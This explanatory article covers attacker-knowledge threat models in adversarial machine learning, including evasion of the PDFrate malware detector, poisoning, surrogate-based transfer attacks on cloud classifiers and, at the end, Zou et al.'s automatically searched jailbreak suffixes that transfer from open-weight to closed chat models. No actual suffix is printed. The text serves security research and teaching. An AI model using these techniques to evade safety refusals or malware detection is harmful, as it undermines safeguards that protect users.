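# White-Box, Gray-Box and Black-Box Attackers: What Attacks on Machine Learning Assume the Attacker Knows

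## What an attacker can know about a machine-learning system

White-box, gray-box and black-box describe how much an attacker knows about the machine-learning system under attack. A white-box attacker knows the whole system. A black-box attacker knows nothing about its internals and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. A gray-box attacker knows only some parts, so the label means little unless you know which ones. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of these attacks, use the labels to state what an attack requires, which determines whom it threatens. A method that needs a full copy of the model is a serious threat to a company that publishes its models, but much less of a threat to one that keeps them on its own servers.

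Attacks have different aims. Evasion alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output, poisoning tampers with a model's training data, and privacy attacks extract facts about the model or its training data. A full description of an attacker, which security researchers call a threat model, therefore states the attacker's aim, knowledge and abilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because a security claim that doesn't specify the attacker is often either impossible to test or trivially easy to refute.

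### What there is to know about a spam filter

Take the spam filter of a large mail provider. A program turns each incoming message into a list of numbers (how often certain words occur, how many links there are, whether the recipient has written to the sender before). A trained model combines the numbers into a score, and messages that score above a cutoff go to the spam folder. A spammer who wants to get an advertisement through might know any of the following:

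- The feature representation, meaning the properties that the program turns into numbers. A spammer unaware that links count has no reason to drop them.
- The architecture, or kind of model: a weighted sum of the features, say, or a neural network with a certain number of layers.
- The weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training produced. A weighted sum has one for each feature.
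- The training data, here the old messages, marked as spam or legitimate, from which the provider built the filter.
- The defense, which is whatever the provider added with spammers in mind, such as a step that turns "che4p" back into "cheap" before scoring.
- The configuration, or settings around the model, such as the cutoff. In an application built on a language model, the system prompt (instructions that the operator places before the user's text) belongs here.
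- The outputs, meaning what comes back after a test message: nothing at all, a verdict, or the score itself.

An attacker's knowledge of a system can go out of date. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a spammer who finds out which words a filter penalizes and misspells them, writing "che4p" for "cheap". Once the provider retrains the filter on the new spam, the filter treats "che4p" as suspicious too.

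The same chapter lists what an attacker can know, as part of a general framework for testing the security of machine-learning systems. It applies the framework to support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes with the widest margin the data allow. The list has five components, and an attacker may have none, some or all of each. Component k.i is the training set or part of it, k.ii is the feature representation, and k.iii is the learning algorithm and the form of its decision function, which is where architecture fits. Component k.iv is the learned parameters, and k.v is feedback from the deployed classifier, such as the labels it assigns to samples the attacker submits. The list has no separate component for the defense or the configuration.

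Biggio and colleagues use these components to define two attackers for their evasion experiments. The attacker with "perfect knowledge" knows the features, the algorithm and the parameters, and needs no feedback because they can compute all the target's decisions privately. The attacker with "limited knowledge" knows the features and the algorithm but not the parameters, so they train a surrogate model on similar data and attack that instead. Inputs that fool the surrogate often fool the target too, which researchers call transfer.

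Neither attacker has the training set. The one with perfect knowledge doesn't need it for evasion, because the decision function alone determines which messages will pass. The training data would matter a great deal to someone trying to poison the filter or find out whether a particular person's mail was in the training set. How well informed an attacker is therefore depends on the goal of the attack.

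### The labels in the NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, meant to give the field a common vocabulary. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, "including the training data, model architecture, and model hyperparameters" (hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training). For generative AI, they also list the model's weights. They concede that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but justify it as a way to test a system against the worst possible adversary.

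Their white-box attacker also knows the mitigations (defenses). The definition therefore includes adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defense using knowledge of how it works. Usage of the word "adaptive" varies, though. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attackers who cooperate, follows the older security usage, in which an adaptive attacker adjusts each query in light of the previous replies and is assumed to know the defenses.

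Vassilev and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one with minimal knowledge of the system, and sometimes none. Such an attacker "might have query access", the ability to send chosen inputs to the model and see some form of its reply, but has no other information about how the developer trained it. This definition covers both a spammer with an account at the provider, who can mail test messages to that account all day, and one who gets a single try and never learns whether the message arrived. It does not specify whether a black-box attacker knows that a defense exists. *Divided We Fall* (2025), which proposes a defense for classifiers, assumes that the black-box attacker does not know, while Carlini and colleagues think it unreasonable to rely on the attacker not knowing.

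Everything between these two is gray-box. Vassilev and colleagues give as examples an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data, and one who knows the feature representation and has data distributed like the training set. The second is very nearly the "perfect-knowledge" attacker of the support vector machine experiments, who knew everything except the training set. Under a strict reading of the NIST definition, that attacker is gray-box.

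### Knowledge, access and affordance

The labels white-box, gray-box and black-box are supposed to describe an attacker's knowledge, but people often use them to make claims about access and affordance as well. Knowledge is what the attacker has learned, such as the weights, the list of features or the workings of a defense. Access is what the attacker can query or read, such as a mailbox that shows where test messages land or a file of weights on a public site. Affordance is what the attacker's situation allows them to do, such as run the model offline, fine-tune it (train it further on examples of their choosing), or place a document where a language model will read it. An attacker can easily have one without another. A former employee of the mail provider may remember the whole feature list but have no way to test a message against the current filter. A stranger with a free account has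 access but initially no knowledge. A spammer who has every weight still cannot change the fact that the recipient has never written to them.

Definitions in the literature tend to blur the distinction between access and knowledge. The survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) sorts attackers by "level of access (knowledge)", as if the two were synonyms. Vassilev and colleagues separate them more clearly. They list query access among an attacker's capabilities, and for generative AI they add three others: control over some of the training data, over resources such as web pages that a model will read while running, and over the model's parameters. These capabilities are close to what affordance means here. Vassilev and colleagues also note that query access varies with how much the user can steer the generation and whether the reply includes probabilities along with the text.

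Some recent authors describe an attacker under several headings instead of using a single label. Duddu and colleagues use seven, including knowledge of the model, knowledge of the data, and interaction, which ranges from no queries through one query and a fixed number to unlimited queries. Their example of a one-query attacker is someone trying to get past a malware classifier on a target machine. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), which reviews 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, likewise separates what the attacker knows about the model from what the deployed service gives out.

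The entries are kept separate because an attacker can often use one to gain another. With enough queries, an attacker can build an approximate copy of a model, which researchers call model extraction. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step toward other attacks, since an attacker who has recovered the architecture and weights can go on to the stronger attacks of the white-box or gray-box settings. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, gives an attacker both the weights and the ability to run the model in private as often as they like. With an API-only model, which users reach only through the provider's interface, the attacker has to work to learn the weights and does not get to run the model in private.

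### Why the weights help

The main thing an attacker gains from the weights is the gradient of the model's score, a list with one number for each input feature. Each number is the rate at which the score rises when that feature increases slightly and the others stay the same. An attacker can therefore lower the score by slightly lowering a feature whose number is positive or raising one whose number is negative. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights, so it is the same for every message.

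Suppose the spam filter uses three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: the density of sales words, the share of words typical of the recipient's ordinary mail, and the density of links. The weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and a message with a score above zero goes to the spam folder. An advertisement with feature values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 scores

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.9

and the filter catches it. Now let the spammer move each feature by at most 0.3. Knowing the weights, the spammer moves each one against the sign of its weight: fewer sales words, more ordinary words, fewer links. The new values are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and the new score is

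2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.15

so the message goes through. The total change is the step size times the sum of the weights with their signs removed, 0.3 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05. No other set of changes within the limit does better, because every feature already contributes as much as it can.

A spammer who knows nothing about the weights can still guess whether to move each of the three features up or down by 0.3. Only one of the eight possible combinations gets the message through. The next best, which moves links the wrong way and the other two features the right way, lowers the score by 0.75, to 0.15, so the message is still classified as spam. With ten features there would be 1,024 combinations. A spammer who has worked out only that sales words and links count against a message, and that ordinary words count in its favor, knows the signs of the three weights. In this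 small case, that is enough to choose the same changes as a spammer who knows the exact weights.

The spammer uses the sizes to work out how far to change the message, but the answer also depends on the configuration. If the provider moves the cutoff from zero to −0.2 without telling anyone, the altered message goes to the spam folder after all, and the spammer needs steps of about 0.32 instead of 0.3. An attacker who only just gets below the cutoff is easy to stop by making it slightly stricter, so Biggio and colleagues model one who pushes the score as far down as the limits permit.

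The more features a model has, the less an attacker needs to change each one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an attacker who moves every input of a linear model by ε can change its score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. The change in score therefore grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays the same. If a filter had a thousand features and weights of the same average size as in the example, moving each feature by only 0.0009 would shift the score by the same 1.05. Random noise has no such effect because the changes that raise the score and those that lower it tend to cancel out.

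Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested the linear case on images of handwritten 3s and 7s. A logistic regression model, which computes a weighted sum and converts it to a probability, misclassified 1.6% of the original images. It misclassified 99% after they shifted every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, raising or lowering each one according to the sign of its weight. The change is visible, but they note that people can still read the digits easily.

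In a neural network the gradient differs from one input to the next, and the attacker has to compute it afresh each time. The method that Goodfellow and colleagues propose for this, the fast gradient sign method, takes the change to the input to be

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the input, y its correct label, J the cost that training tried to make small, and ∇ₓ J the gradient of that cost with respect to the input. The attacker wants the cost to rise, and so moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises it. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, and it is the reason the method calls for white-box knowledge: without θ the attacker cannot evaluate the formula on the target. With it, one efficient computation is enough. For a network the result is only an approximation, because the method treats a curved function as if it were straight, yet it caused a neural network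 to misclassify 89.4% of altered digits at the same ε of 0.25. In a demonstration on a photograph, with GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, an ε of 0.007 changed the model's answer, and a change that small is imperceptible.

An attacker without the weights can sometimes work out the gradient from the model's replies. If the spam filter reported its scores, the spammer could send the original message, then a version with the first feature raised by 0.1, and see the score rise from 0.9 to 1.1, which gives a first weight of 2. Four messages would reveal all three weights, provided the spammer could change one feature at a time. Some services explain their decisions by returning the gradient itself, and a single reply is then enough to identify the weights of a linear model, as Oksuz and colleagues recount from earlier work by Milli and others. In the same work, a copy of a digit classifier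 reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels. Such attacks are still usually called "black-box" and the parameters remain hidden, although the attacker can learn almost as much as someone who has the model.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the ten cases

Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. In its modern form, his principle is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a small key, which its owner can easily replace. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and assume the attacker knows how the defense works. Whether that assumption suits a model that outsiders can reach only through an interface is disputed.

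The ten cases that follow date from 2014 to 2026, and each has a public account detailed enough to show which items in the spam-filter list the attacker had. Some attackers had a complete copy of the system, others had an interface and a limited number of queries, and some planted text for a system whose replies they would never see. The targets range from classifiers of files and images to commercial language models. The cases were chosen for contrast, so their success rates are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in general.

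## Partial knowledge: evading the PDFrate malware detector in 2014

PDFrate was a public website where anyone could upload a PDF and get a score from 0 to 100% estimating how likely it was to be malicious. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) took malicious files that PDFrate scored at or near 100% and tried to lower their scores without breaking the malware inside. They had no inside access and never saw the trained model, but PDFrate's developers had published enough about it for an outsider to rebuild most of it. We can therefore list exactly what a gray-box attacker knew and compare attackers who knew different parts.

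### What PDFrate's creators published

Smutz and Stavrou built PDFrate as a research system and described it in a paper and a technical report. Its classifier was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each of which applied a series of tests to a file and then voted on whether it was malicious. The file's score was the share of trees that voted "malicious". The trees used 202 features, such as the file's size, the number of pages and fonts, and the length of the author's name.

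Smutz and Stavrou published PDFrate's algorithm and settings, descriptions of 135 of its 202 features, and fingerprints of the 10,000 training files, half benign and half malicious. The files came from Contagio, a collection that malware researchers share online, so anyone could look them up. On that collection, PDFrate was 99% accurate and wrongly flagged 0.2% of benign files, according to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019). Smutz and Stavrou did not publish the trained trees, the other 67 features, or a cutoff above which a file counted as malicious.

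Šrndić and Laskov had to reconstruct the rest. The descriptions of the 135 features varied in detail, so they wrote their own code for each feature, uploaded test files to PDFrate, and adjusted the code until its results matched the information the site displayed about each file. They also found all but one of the training files. A forest trained on those files, using only the 135 features, gave scores similar to those of the live service. They describe the reconstruction as time-consuming expert work but only a small hurdle for a motivated attacker.

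### Four attackers with different knowledge

Šrndić and Laskov compared four attackers, all of whom knew the 135 features. The first knew only the features (F), the second also had the training files (FT), the third knew the features and the classification algorithm with its settings (FC), and the fourth had all of this information (FTC).

Attackers without the training files used a different collection of the same size as a substitute, made up of malicious files uploaded to the virus-scanning service VirusTotal and benign files from Google searches. Those who didn't know the algorithm trained a support vector machine instead of a random forest. The substitute files were a poor match for the originals. A support vector machine trained on them classified only 61% of the original training files correctly, whereas one trained on the originals classified 98.5% of the substitutes correctly.

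Šrndić and Laskov used two methods. In the first, a mimicry attack, the attacker picks a benign PDF and changes the malicious one so that as many features as possible take the benign file's values. They did this with 30 benign files for each malicious one, scored the results on their local model and uploaded only the best. The second method comes from *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), which they had written with Biggio and others. It follows the gradient of the local model toward a lower score, with an extra term that pulls the features toward those of known benign files. They could run this attack only on the support vector machines, because a random forest's score jumps whenever a tree changes its vote, which leaves no usable gradient.

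They tested each attack on 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, which should have been especially hard to disguise. Before the attacks, 97 of them scored 100%. The attackers did all their work offline and did not use PDFrate's scores to improve a file. These are the median scores that PDFrate gave the altered files:

| What the attacker knew | Local model | Training files | Attack | Median score |
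|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Support vector machine | Substitute | Mimicry | 42% |
| Features | Support vector machine | Substitute | Gradient | about 33% |
| Features and classifier | Random forest | Substitute | Mimicry | 37% |
| Features and training files | Support vector machine | Original | Mimicry | between 28% and 42% |
| Features and training files | Support vector machine | Original | Gradient | 29% |
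| All three | Random forest | Original | Mimicry | 28% |

The attacker who knew only the features came within about five points of the one who knew all three components. With a 50% cutoff, at least three-quarters of the altered files would have passed as benign in every experiment except mimicry by the attacker who knew only the features.

Knowing the classifier helped little. An attacker who knew it but lacked the training files did worse (37%) than one who knew only the features and used the gradient method (about 33%). This doesn't show that the extra knowledge did harm, because an attacker who knows that the target is a random forest can still train a support vector machine and follow its gradient. Šrndić and Laskov did not test that combination.

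The training files were more useful, partly because they let the attacker predict PDFrate's score, which is valuable to an attacker who gets only one try. When the attacker used the right algorithm with substitute training files, the local model gave the altered files a median score of 18%, but PDFrate gave them 37%. With the original training files, the local model gave 29% and PDFrate gave 28%.

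Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowing the features contributed most to the attack. Without them, an attacker can't train a comparable local model and, as with the spam filter, doesn't know what to change. The training data and the algorithm are easier to replace, because anyone can collect benign and malicious PDFs, and different algorithms trained on similar data often learn similar distinctions. But the experiments don't show how well an attacker would do without the features, because all four attackers knew the same 135. Šrndić and Laskov left that case for future work because they knew of no technique for it.

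### Changing a file instead of a list of numbers

The spammer in the earlier example could change each feature independently within the allowed limits. A malware author has to produce a real file that still works, and there may be no such file for a given list of feature values. Researchers call this the inverse mapping problem.

Šrndić and Laskov exploited a difference between how PDFrate and ordinary PDF readers process a file. PDFrate searched the raw bytes from beginning to end for certain patterns. A PDF reader starts at the end, finds an index and jumps to the objects listed there, so it ignores text in any part of the file that the index doesn't mention. PDFrate still counted that text. By inserting such text, Šrndić and Laskov could raise or lower 35 features and raise another 33. Wepawet, a separate malware-analysis service, confirmed that the exploits in the altered files still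 worked.

In one example, the gradient method produced a target with a file size of −426,760 bytes, a PDF version of −4, and an author field that had zero length but contained two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters. The finished file had an 11-character author field. The target had no JavaScript keywords, but the original file had three and Šrndić and Laskov could only raise that count, so it stayed at three. The inserted text increased the file's size from 2,726 to 26,782 bytes, which also changed a feature they could not modify directly, the position of the first mention of a form, from 7% to 0.7% of the way through the file.

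Šrndić and Laskov dealt with this by converting the features into file changes one at a time and accepting the resulting values, which were usually close enough to lower the score. Smutz and Stavrou had earlier tested PDFrate with an attack that replaced the six most important features of malicious files with random values typical of benign ones. Accuracy fell sharply, but they had changed only the lists of feature values, not the files. When Šrndić and Laskov tried a version with ten features on real files, they could change only five of the ten, and the attack was ineffective.

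Smutz and Stavrou had also proposed defending the classifier by training it on examples of the attack they expected. This worked against that attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% when Šrndić and Laskov used mimicry instead. Adding mimicry examples to the training data restored accuracy. The defense therefore depends on how much the defender knows about the attacker.

### The FAIL framework

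The letters F, T and C leave out what the attacker can change. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, add this to a framework with four dimensions. The attackers of PDFrate can be described as follows:

- Features are the properties of an input that the attacker knows. For PDFrate, this was 135 of 202.
- Algorithm is the learning method the attacker uses to prepare the attack, which may differ from the target's. Two of the PDFrate attackers used the correct one, with its settings, and two used a support vector machine.
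- Instances are the labeled training examples the attacker has. Two attackers had 9,999 of the 10,000 training files, and two had none of them.
- Leverage is the set of features the attacker can change. For all four attackers, this was 68 of 202, and they could only increase 33 of those.

FAIL covers more than knowledge, because leverage describes what the attacker can do. But FAIL has no dimension for the target's replies, which Suciu and colleagues treat as part of the attacker's budget, for example as a limit on the number of queries.

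Suciu and colleagues also ask, under features, whether the attacker knows the exact feature values. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a study of attacks on credit card fraud detection, explains why this is a separate question. A fraudster may know how a bank computes its features but lack the data needed to compute them, because some features use information from outside the transaction being checked.

### What happened when the attacker lost each part

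Suciu and colleagues tested the framework by taking away one part at a time. In their evasion experiment, the attacker altered images of handwritten digits to fool a neural network. They also tested their own poisoning attack, StingRay, which adds inconspicuous examples to the training data so that the trained model misclassifies one chosen target. They used StingRay against a neural network that classifies photographs and against Drebin, an Android malware detector that computes a weighted sum of 545,333 features.

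The table shows how often the attacks worked on the real target. For poisoning, it counts only attacks that had first worked on the attacker's own model, since a sensible attacker wouldn't launch the others. Each range covers different versions of the same restriction.

| Restriction on the attacker | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, photographs | Poisoning, Android malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 50% |
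| Some features unknown | 3–7% | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| Different architecture, algorithm or settings | 10–20% | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Only part of the training set | 18% | 68% | 27% |
| Some or all training examples different | 18–19% | 62–69% | 21–29% |
| Some features impossible to change | 4–80% | 70–78% | 32% |

Knowing less hardly hurt the attack on the photograph classifier. An attacker who knew only about two-thirds of the pixels succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 70% for one who knew everything. Limiting leverage seemed to help, since success rose to 78% when the attacker could change only three-quarters of the pixels. Suciu and colleagues suggest that smaller changes make the poisoned images less conspicuous. But the experiment had only 100 targets, so an eight-point difference could easily be chance.

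The evasion attack was much more fragile. Losing any one kind of knowledge cut its success rate on the target to 20% or less, although it still worked on the attacker's own model at least 67% of the time. An attacker without feedback from the target would therefore have greatly overestimated its success. The attack tolerated some limits on which pixels the attacker could change, and it still succeeded 80% of the time when the attacker could change 62% of them.

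The PDFrate attackers did well even with substitutes for both the training data and the algorithm. One likely reason is that Šrndić and Laskov's gradient attack moved the malicious files well past the local model's cutoff, which left more room for differences between that model and PDFrate. The digit attack made small changes, which may have been just enough to fool the local model but too little to fool a slightly different one.

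Hiding features from the attacker made the most difference for the Android detector. An attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded 12% of the time, and one who knew 20% succeeded 3% of the time. Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping features secret is the most promising defense for a linear classifier like this one. Šrndić and Laskov also recommend hiding a "critical mass" of knowledge about the features, even though a third of PDFrate's features were already secret and this did not prevent evasion.

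The two results are compatible if the information in the hidden features matters more than their number. The local copy of PDFrate lacked 67 features but gave nearly the same scores as the real one, so those features probably added little information to the other 135. In the Android experiment, a model built on the known features was a very inaccurate copy of the original. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the studies used different kinds of attack. Suciu and colleagues also tested features that stayed secret, whereas Šrndić and Laskov used PDFrate's output to refine their versions of the features.

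### Mismatched knowledge in Android malware detection

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measure the value of partial knowledge on a much larger scale. Their attacker hides Android malware by adding pieces of code from benign apps, which changes the malware's features but preserves its behavior. The target detector returns only a benign or malicious verdict, and the attacker can query it at most 20 times per app. Before the attack, the attacker uses a surrogate detector to train a program that chooses which code to add and when to submit the app.

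The researchers built detectors from seven types of classifier, three sets of features and two training years, giving 42 possible surrogates and 42 possible targets. When the surrogate differed from the target only in its training examples, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time and took 3.6 queries on average. Across all 1,764 pairings, most of them mismatched in other ways too, it succeeded 78.8% of the time and took 7.4 queries. Knowing the classifier type, features and training year therefore raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points. These averages don't show how much each contributed, because the mismatched pairs could differ in one, two or all three. All the rates are for malware that every detector had caught before the attacker altered it.

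McFadden and colleagues also tested an attacker who chose at random which code to add and when to submit the app. Just by adding benign code and trying up to 20 times, this attacker succeeded 59.4% of the time across all pairings. Training on a surrogate, usually a mismatched one, raised the success rate by about 19 points.

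## Attacks built on one model and used on another

The PDFrate attackers trained their local models on PDFs already labeled benign or malicious. Collecting and labeling data often takes the most work in copying a classifier, and Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that an attacker can get the labels from the target itself. Their attacker sends images to a remote classifier, records the label it returns for each one, and trains a surrogate on the results. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradients to guide changes to the images, as in the gradient attack on PDFrate.

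### The 2016 attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

MetaMind, Amazon and Google each ran a service that trained a classifier on a customer's data and then answered queries. Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, so the targets were their own digit classifiers, not products that other people relied on. None of the services let them see or change the trained model. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) attacks Cloud Vision, an image-recognition service that Google trained on its own data, and points out that the Google system attacked in 2016 was a different one.

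The researchers had supplied the training data, but the attacker they simulated did not use it. This attacker knew that the inputs were 28 × 28 images of digits, that there were ten possible answers, and which label the target gave to each image. Amazon also returned probabilities, which the researchers ignored. The features of an image classifier are usually just the pixels, which gave this attacker an important advantage over the PDFrate attackers, who had to rebuild 135 features by hand.

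The attack has six steps:

1. Collect a small seed set of images. One seed set had 150 images from the MNIST test set, which the services had not trained on. Another had 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, ten of each.
2. Choose an architecture for the surrogate. The task is enough of a guide, since convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns, are the usual choice for images.
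3. Send the images to the target and record the labels.
4. Train the surrogate on the labeled images.
5. Use the surrogate to make one new image from each existing one, and return to step 3 with the new images.
6. After a few rounds, alter ordinary images with the fast gradient sign method, using the surrogate's gradients, and send them to the target.

In step 5 the attacker has to decide which images are worth a query. Random noise didn't work, and surrogates trained on it failed to learn. Papernot and colleagues instead compute each new image as

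x_new = x + λ · sign(J(x)[label])

where J(x)[label] is the gradient of the surrogate's output for the label that the target gave to x, and λ is a step of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The new image lies in the direction in which the surrogate's answer is most sensitive. The purpose is to spend queries where they help to locate the target's decision boundaries, which are the borders between inputs that get different labels. Reversing the direction every few rounds made the copies better. In a test on a neural network that the researchers had trained themselves, the surrogate's agreement with the target rose from 78% to 89%.

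Each round doubles the number of labeled images, so 100 seed images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To save queries, the attacker can extend only a random sample of 400 images in each round after the third, which gives a total of 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 images after six rounds.

MetaMind's classifier was about 95% accurate on ordinary digits. With a step of 0.3 per pixel, it misread 84.2% of the altered images made using the surrogate that started with MNIST images, and 78.7% of those made using the surrogate that started with the trackpad drawings. The table gives the results for Amazon and Google at the same step size, with 100 seed images.

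| Labels requested | Amazon, neural network surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, neural network surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

These rates cover all 10,000 test images, including the roughly 8% that both classifiers got wrong before any attack. A step of 0.3 is also a large change, although the researchers say people can still read the digits. Even so, the rates are not far below the 99% that Goodfellow and colleagues achieved with access to the weights, on an easier task with two digits and a step of 0.25.

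Amazon's documentation described its model as a logistic regression, so the logistic surrogate happened to be the right type. This gave it an advantage of almost nine percentage points at 800 queries but none at 6,400, so more queries made up for a wrong guess about the model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), which reports attacks on the same two services, distinguishes transfer within one type of model from transfer between types. Attackers can use both.

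Architecture mattered more in an experiment on a digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained locally. At a step of 0.4, images made with a surrogate of the same architecture fooled the target 75.7% of the time. Surrogates with eight other architectures had success rates between 43% and 66%, and the three worst were those without convolutional layers. A lead of ten points or more is a real advantage for an attacker who knows the design, although the gap narrowed at larger steps and the researchers call the effect of architecture limited.

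### Why attacks transfer

An altered image transfers when the same change moves it across a decision boundary in both models. The surrogate's boundaries must therefore lie roughly where the target's do, and they can do so without the surrogate being accurate. The surrogate built from the trackpad drawings classified only 67% of the MNIST test images correctly, yet its attacks worked on MetaMind's classifier more than three-quarters of the time. In a separate test with traffic signs, attacks from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two surrogates with 71%.

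The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so two models whose gradients have the same signs would produce the same altered image. Papernot and colleagues found that the signs for their surrogates and the local target agreed far more often than expected by chance. The agreement was concentrated in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and grew as the surrogate trained. Surrogates whose attacks transferred poorly had fewer pixels where the signs usually matched.

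Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turn this into a formula. Suppose that the attacker may move an input by a total distance of ε and moves it along the surrogate's gradient. For small changes, the target's loss (its error on the correct label) rises by about

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker who has the target's weights can make θ zero and the cosine 1. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that a surrogate preserves.

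The spam filter with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 has a gradient of length √5.25, or about 2.29. A spammer who knows these weights and may move a message by a distance of 0.5 can lower its score by 1.15, from 0.9 to −0.25. If the spammer has only a surrogate with weights 1, −1 and 1, the cosine between its gradient and the filter's is 0.88, and the score falls by 1.01 to −0.11, so the message gets through. With surrogate weights of 0.5, −1 and 1, the cosine is 0.73 and the score falls only to 0.07, so the filter catches the message. Both surrogates have the correct signs, which was enough when the limit applied to each feature separately. With a limit on total distance, the attack also depends on the relative sizes of the weights.

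The gradient length ‖g‖ depends only on the target, so some targets are easier to attack whatever surrogate the attacker uses. Demontis and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same algorithm, one with weak and one with strong regularization (a penalty during training that keeps a model simple). The weakly regularized models, which were more complex, had longer gradients and were more vulnerable.

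Attacks that alter a model's input transfer better when the surrogate is simple, although they require larger changes. The loss of a complex model has many small bumps and dips that depend on the exact training examples, and an attack can exploit one that exists in no other model. A simpler surrogate has a smoother loss, which is more likely to resemble the target's. Poisoning attacks, by contrast, usually worked best with surrogates regularized about as strongly as the target.

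In their main evasion experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained the target models on 5,900 images of 8s and 9s and the surrogate models on 5,900 different ones. The attacker sent no queries to the targets. Cutting the attacker's data to about 1,200 images made little difference for simple surrogates. The main findings also held for Android malware.

Demontis and colleagues call this attacker black-box, but under the NIST definitions the attacker is gray-box, because they know the features and have data like the target's. The experiment shows that an attacker with similar data can do without the model's replies. Papernot and colleagues' attacker had only 100 images but received at least 800 replies. An attacker with neither similar data nor replies could not train a useful surrogate and would need to find a related model that someone else had trained.

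An attack built on a surrogate can succeed more often than one built directly on the target. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images altered with a step of 0.15, as a defense, and attacked it with a step of 0.3. The fast gradient sign method succeeded 10% of the time with the target's own gradients and 39% of the time with a surrogate's. The defense had made the gradient near each image uninformative but left the decision boundary close enough to cross, a failure they call gradient masking. A white-box attacker can also train a surrogate, so knowing the weights is not a handicap. When the researchers instead trained the classifier on images altered with a step of 0.3, the surrogate attack at that step succeeded only 1.3% of the time.

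### From open-weight chat models to closed ones

By 2023, attackers no longer had to train a surrogate to attack a commercial chat model, because anyone could download similar models. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an input that gets around the refusal is called a jailbreak. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched automatically for jailbreaks on open-weight models and then tried them on closed ones.

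The method adds a string of text, the suffix, after a harmful request. It searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, on the theory that a model that has started to agree will usually continue. Text can't change by a small amount the way a pixel can, so the program uses the gradient only to pick out tokens (the word fragments that the model reads) that might be worth swapping. It tries a batch of swaps on the model, keeps the best one and repeats the process for 500 steps.

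To find one suffix that works across many requests and models, Zou and colleagues ran the search on 25 harmful requests and several models at once, adding up the losses. A suffix that exploits a quirk of one model will do badly on the others, so the search favors weaknesses that the models share. They made two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, and a third using those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight chat model. They then tested the suffixes on 388 new requests. The table shows how often each closed model made a reasonable attempt to comply.

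| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row counts a request as a success if any of the three suffixes, or all three joined together, got an answer, so it describes an attacker who can try four times and see which reply is useful. The middle rows better describe an attacker with one attempt. PaLM-2's figures also favor the attack, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies for each input and counted a success if any of them complied.

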